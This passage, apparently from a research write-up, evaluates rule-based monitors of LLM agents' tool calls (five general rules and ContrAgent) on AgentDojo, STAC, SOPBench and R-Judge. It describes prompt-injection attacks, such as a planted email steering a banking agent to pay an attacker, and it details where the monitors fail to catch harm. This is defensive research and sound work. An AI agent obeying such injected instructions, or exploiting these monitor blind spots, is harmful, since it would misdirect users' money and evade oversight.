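In many cases, the alarm would have come early enough to be useful. In 52.4% of successful attacks in GPT-4o runs, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7% it came at that call, and in 29.9% there was no alarm. An early alarm isn't always a warning about the attack, though, because a monitor that flags every payment may first raise an alarm over a payment the user wanted.

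In the STAC test, the monitor received each chain of tool calls with its harmful last step included, and it flagged that step in 347 chains (71.8%). Three independently run monitoring engines, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same chains as the researchers' own program. This is good evidence that the software applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules were the right ones. The 136 chains the monitor missed ended in actions that none of the five rules covered, such as editing a calendar or a spam filter. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms the same rules would cause.

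### Tying the rule to the payee

An agent could make the same three calls in the same order in two banking runs, reading the inbox, looking up past transactions and sending money. In one run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the payment goes to an account in the transaction history. In the other, an email planted by an attacker asks the agent to "pay the March difference", and the payment goes to an account that appears only in that email. Because the sequence of calls is identical, only the payee distinguishes the runs.

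The rule that flags only payments to payees missing from the earlier records uses that difference. Compared with the rule against any unapproved payment, it lowered detection on GPT-4o's banking runs from 79.2% to 70.0% and false alarms from 44% to 24%. Alarms were 2.9 times as common on attacks as on harmless runs, up from 1.8 times. False alarms fell for 20 of the 22 models and rose for none. A similar rule for emails to people outside the user's directory made a smaller difference, lowering detection from 42.5% to 39.2% and false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9%.

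Refining two of the five rules had a smaller effect on the monitor as a whole. In a pooled test on all four groups of tasks, the two refinements lowered the false alarm rate from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection stayed almost unchanged at about 69%. Many harmless runs still triggered one of the unrefined rules.

Xiao and colleagues got far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo by giving ContrAgent more information about each task. In recorded GPT-4o runs under the benchmark's main attack, ContrAgent would have cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. It would have blocked only one of the tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

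The comparison between the two monitors is unfair because ContrAgent took each task's legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solution, so it had advance information about whom the user might reasonably pay. A real banking assistant doesn't have this information for an open-ended request. The result is better read as an estimate of what a monitor could do if an application supplied it, for example through a list of payees the user had already approved.

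Xiao and colleagues learned rules from recorded attacks and report that 0.79% of attacks then succeeded. They tested the rules on the same attacks, so the figure doesn't predict how well the rules would work on new ones.

Even with the list of targets, ContrAgent missed some attacks across the 22 models whose runs it replayed. In 82% of the missed attacks, the agent made no malicious tool call, so a monitor on tool calls had nothing to block. The attacker had only distracted the agent from its task or influenced what it told the user.

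SOPBench is a more favorable setting because its procedures are explicit. ContrAgent detected about 75% of the benchmark's unsafe recorded runs. It wrongly flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of 23 models, and the highest false alarm rate was 4.5%. A company with written procedures for refunds or identity checks is closer to SOPBench than to AgentDojo.

### Two results on R-Judge

R-Judge contains 571 records of agent runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. Many of the unsafe ones involve a privacy leak, misinformation or bad advice. In such cases the agent may call permitted tools in a permitted order and still do harm through what it writes. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging records at random.

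Yet ContrAgent scored very well on the same 571 records.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| five general rules | 62% | 23.6% | 34% |
| ContrAgent | 97.0% | 87.0% | 91.8% |

Xiao and colleagues wrote their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, while the five rules came from general categories of action and used only tool names. ContrAgent can also search messages for patterns and take into account what the agent has read. According to Xiao and colleagues, much of the result comes from one contract, which requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a new confirmation before it sends anything out. R-Judge's records almost never contain an approval, so this contract probably flags nearly any outgoing action that follows untrusted content, which is still more selective than flagging every outgoing action.

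General rules about tool names work poorly on this collection, as the low score shows. The high score came from a monitor whose developers knew which risks to expect, and it would probably be lower on risks that R-Judge doesn't describe.

The paper on the five rules concludes from their low score that structural monitoring can't catch most of the unsafe records in R-Judge, and that other rule-based checks would do no better. ContrAgent's result suggests that this is too pessimistic, since it also checks fixed rules without using a language model during the run. But Xiao and colleagues agree that structural monitoring can't catch the records ContrAgent missed, which were unsafe because of what they meant. The one system they cite as scoring higher, AgentAuditor, uses a language model as its judge.
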